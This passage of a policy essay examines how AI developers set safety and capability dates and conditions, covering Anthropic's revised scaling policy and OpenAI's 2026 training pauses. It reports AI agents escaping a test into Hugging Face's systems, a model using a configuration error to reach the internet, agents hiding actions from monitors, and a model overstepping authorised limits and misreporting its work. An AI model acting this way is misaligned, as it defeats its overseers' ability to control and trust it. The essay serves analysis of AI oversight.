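| Release | The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 | Customers, investors and sales staff | Testers get too little time |
| Capability | OpenAI's automated researcher by March 2028 | Investors and ambitious researchers | The ability arrives before the safeguards |

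Anthropic's record has mild examples of the danger of setting dates for safety goals, such as the tracing prototype it finished under a less ambitious name. Changing a goal can be sensible when researchers learn that the original wording was wrong. But the developer usually decides this alone, and it benefits from a definition that is easier to meet.

Release dates have a worse history. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet its launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had days to examine new OpenAI models, where they once had months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. One person who had tested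 the older GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. These accounts came largely from unnamed people. They are fairly good evidence that release dates shortened testing, but weak evidence that OpenAI missed specific dangers as a result.

In 2026 AI developers sometimes put safety concerns ahead of a planned release. Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* reports that Anthropic cancelled the release of its Mythos model in April because it was good at finding flaws in software, then released a derived version under tighter restrictions in June. OpenAI held back a model that September. In both cases the company recognised a problem and managers acted on it. These decisions do not show that testing is usually adequate, because a model released after too little testing would not attract the same attention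 unless it later caused harm.

OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher is the clearest example of a capability date. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that the chief executive set two targets in a livestream: an assistant as good as a research intern by September 2026, and a system able to handle whole research projects by 2028. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had reached the first target, "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

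OpenAI's claim depends heavily on that definition. According to the same announcement, over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, so this does not disprove the claim, but an outside examiner might have set a stricter test. Capability dates, like safety dates, can evidently lead developers to grade themselves generously.

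OpenAI also admitted that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself, and that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research* reports that the company made the announcement a day after acknowledging another case of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI promises to slow down or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough, so the 2028 date is in principle conditional.

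The company's target date for superalignment falls eight months before its target date for the automated researcher, which is the safer order. But the superalignment team no longer exists, while the company still publicly repeats the date for the automated researcher.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that an automated researcher could also do safety research, so building one sooner might help to solve alignment sooner. The argument works only if the first such systems are safe enough for people to rely on their safety research, and the date cannot guarantee that. Some of the ability may already be arriving. *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site InfoCity, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was OpenAI's first public model to reach the "high" level for speeding up the development of new AI. It says OpenAI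 expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was a conditional commitment. It defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund quote a later description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The natural reading was that Anthropic would stop if its models became dangerous before its protections were ready.

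The promise always had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger levels without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

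The new policy of 24 February 2026 removed the language that implied a pause. Anthropic now commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures, including security that could stop a foreign state from stealing its models, became recommendations for the whole industry. In place of the implied pause, the company offered the roadmap and the Risk Reports, in which it must explain why it decided to go ahead with its models.

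Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused while less careful rivals carried on, those rivals would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report a second reason. Declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a motive not to declare it.

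The first argument depends on how likely a pause is to persuade others to stop, and on how much of the danger comes from the pausing developer's own models. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are competing. To use invented numbers, the chance of a disaster is 5 percent if both carry on, 1 percent if both pause, and 7 percent if only the careful one pauses. Pausing alone then makes the world more dangerous, as Anthropic fears. But if there is a chance *p* that the pause persuades the other developer, or its government, to stop as well, the expected danger is 7 − 6*p* percent, which is below 5 percent if *p* is more than a third. And if the careful developer's own models caused much of the danger, its pause alone might reduce the risk from 5 to 4 percent, making it worthwhile even if nobody followed.

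Williams and Freund think a pause could have had this kind of influence, because it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious. They doubt that a Risk Report could do the same if Anthropic used it to admit unacceptable danger but justify releasing the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

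They first reacted negatively to the policy but became more positive as they studied it. They see three things Anthropic could have done when safeguards were not ready. It could have kept its promise and paused, but it thought it would then lose its place at the front of the field. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little danger. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and published more information. They prefer the last because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

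But the roadmap doesn't tie the release of dangerous models to safeguards, as the old promise did. Anthropic can miss a roadmap goal and still release its next model. Kosovo's experience also gives this defence only limited support. The UN's conditions there failed partly because Kosovo's government could not make Belgrade negotiate, whereas Anthropic can pause its own work without its rivals' help, even though it depends on them to make the whole industry safe.

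Conditions also kept changing under the new policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth revision in less than five months, contains a different test for AI that can automate research. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July it was whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or whether AI progress had doubled in speed, probably because of automation. The later test is more detailed, and it is hard to tell which a model would meet first. Anthropic lists its revisions openly, but fewer people are likely to notice a reworded threshold than a missed date.

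Anthropic did pause some work a few months later, although it no longer implied that it would. On 14 August it said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Just over two weeks later, it disclosed that it had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). This shows that a developer can pause without having promised to. But the incidents were already public and Anthropic's main rival had announced its own pause, so Anthropic was under unusual pressure.

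### OpenAI's shelved model and its pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its development over safety for the first time, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for slowing down, early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical abilities in cyber attacks. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models improve by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*).

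Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing AI development means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not fixing the length of a delay. Like others who prefer conditions to dates, she does not say who decides how much time is enough. Axios reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that defines its danger levels, so the company was revising its own rules while deciding how to apply them.

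OpenAI's data show that a pause can be narrower than it sounds. After the company tightened the rules for Astra on 7 August, the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this, and it sensibly concluded that debates about slowing AI should consider where the computing power goes.

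On 20 September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It said it would resume only when it was confident in its safeguards. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who is responsible for safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had improved in some respects. It fell short at staying within the limits of what users had authorised and at telling them what work it had done.

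In both cases a condition took priority over the schedule. OpenAI gave something up in a competitive market by making these decisions, so they are better evidence of sincerity than a junta's announcement that the country is not ready to vote. But OpenAI does not seem to have promised the public an October release, and cancelling a private plan is less embarrassing than breaking a public promise.

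Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws, restricted internet access, and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting agents down. The pause clearly led to specific repairs, though OpenAI claimed only that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding what they were doing.

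OpenAI judged for itself when it had met the condition, and it did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, 22 days afterwards. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had also found weaknesses in a trial review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

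On 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that this was days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI had postponed its own share listing until 2027 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing gives some reason to suspect commercial pressure, but it does not show that OpenAI lowered its standards. Better evidence would be a comparison of the two models on the tests GPT-6.1 failed, ideally by someone outside the company.

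Here, a condition served mainly as a reason to delay something OpenAI wanted to do. Bougainville's agreement set a latest date for its referendum because delay was the main danger. For an AI release, the main danger is haste, so the equivalent protection would be an earliest date or an outside evaluator who could block the release. An earliest date alone would only make a developer wait, and the developer could spend that time on something other than safety.

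### Do dates make people trust developers?

Williams and Freund report that Anthropic lost some people's trust when it changed its policy. Many had understood its promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Critics complained that the company had made the promise look firmer than it was, which gave them reason to doubt its new promises too. Williams and Freund sympathise with the critics but largely accept Anthropic's reasons for the change. They expect that whether Anthropic can regain trust will depend on whether it carries out the new policy.

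This evidence concerns breaking or weakening a conditional promise, not publishing dates. It also comes from the reactions of people who follow AI policy closely, and Williams and Freund cite no survey. The praise for OpenAI's pause in August is also weak evidence about publishing dates, because Toner and Freedman were responding to something the company had done. Freedman added that the strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment.

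It is therefore an open question whether a published date makes people trust a developer more. Researchers could study this much as Tomz studied empty threats, by describing the same safety work to different groups, with and without a date. They could also vary whether the company finished on time and whether an outsider had checked. The answers might differ between the public and experts, who are more likely to know that the developer graded itself.

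The closest indirect evidence comes from corporate climate targets. Companies got credit for announcing targets and faced little visible penalty for missing them. If AI developers get a similar response, committing to a date could win them trust years before anyone knows whether they deserved it.
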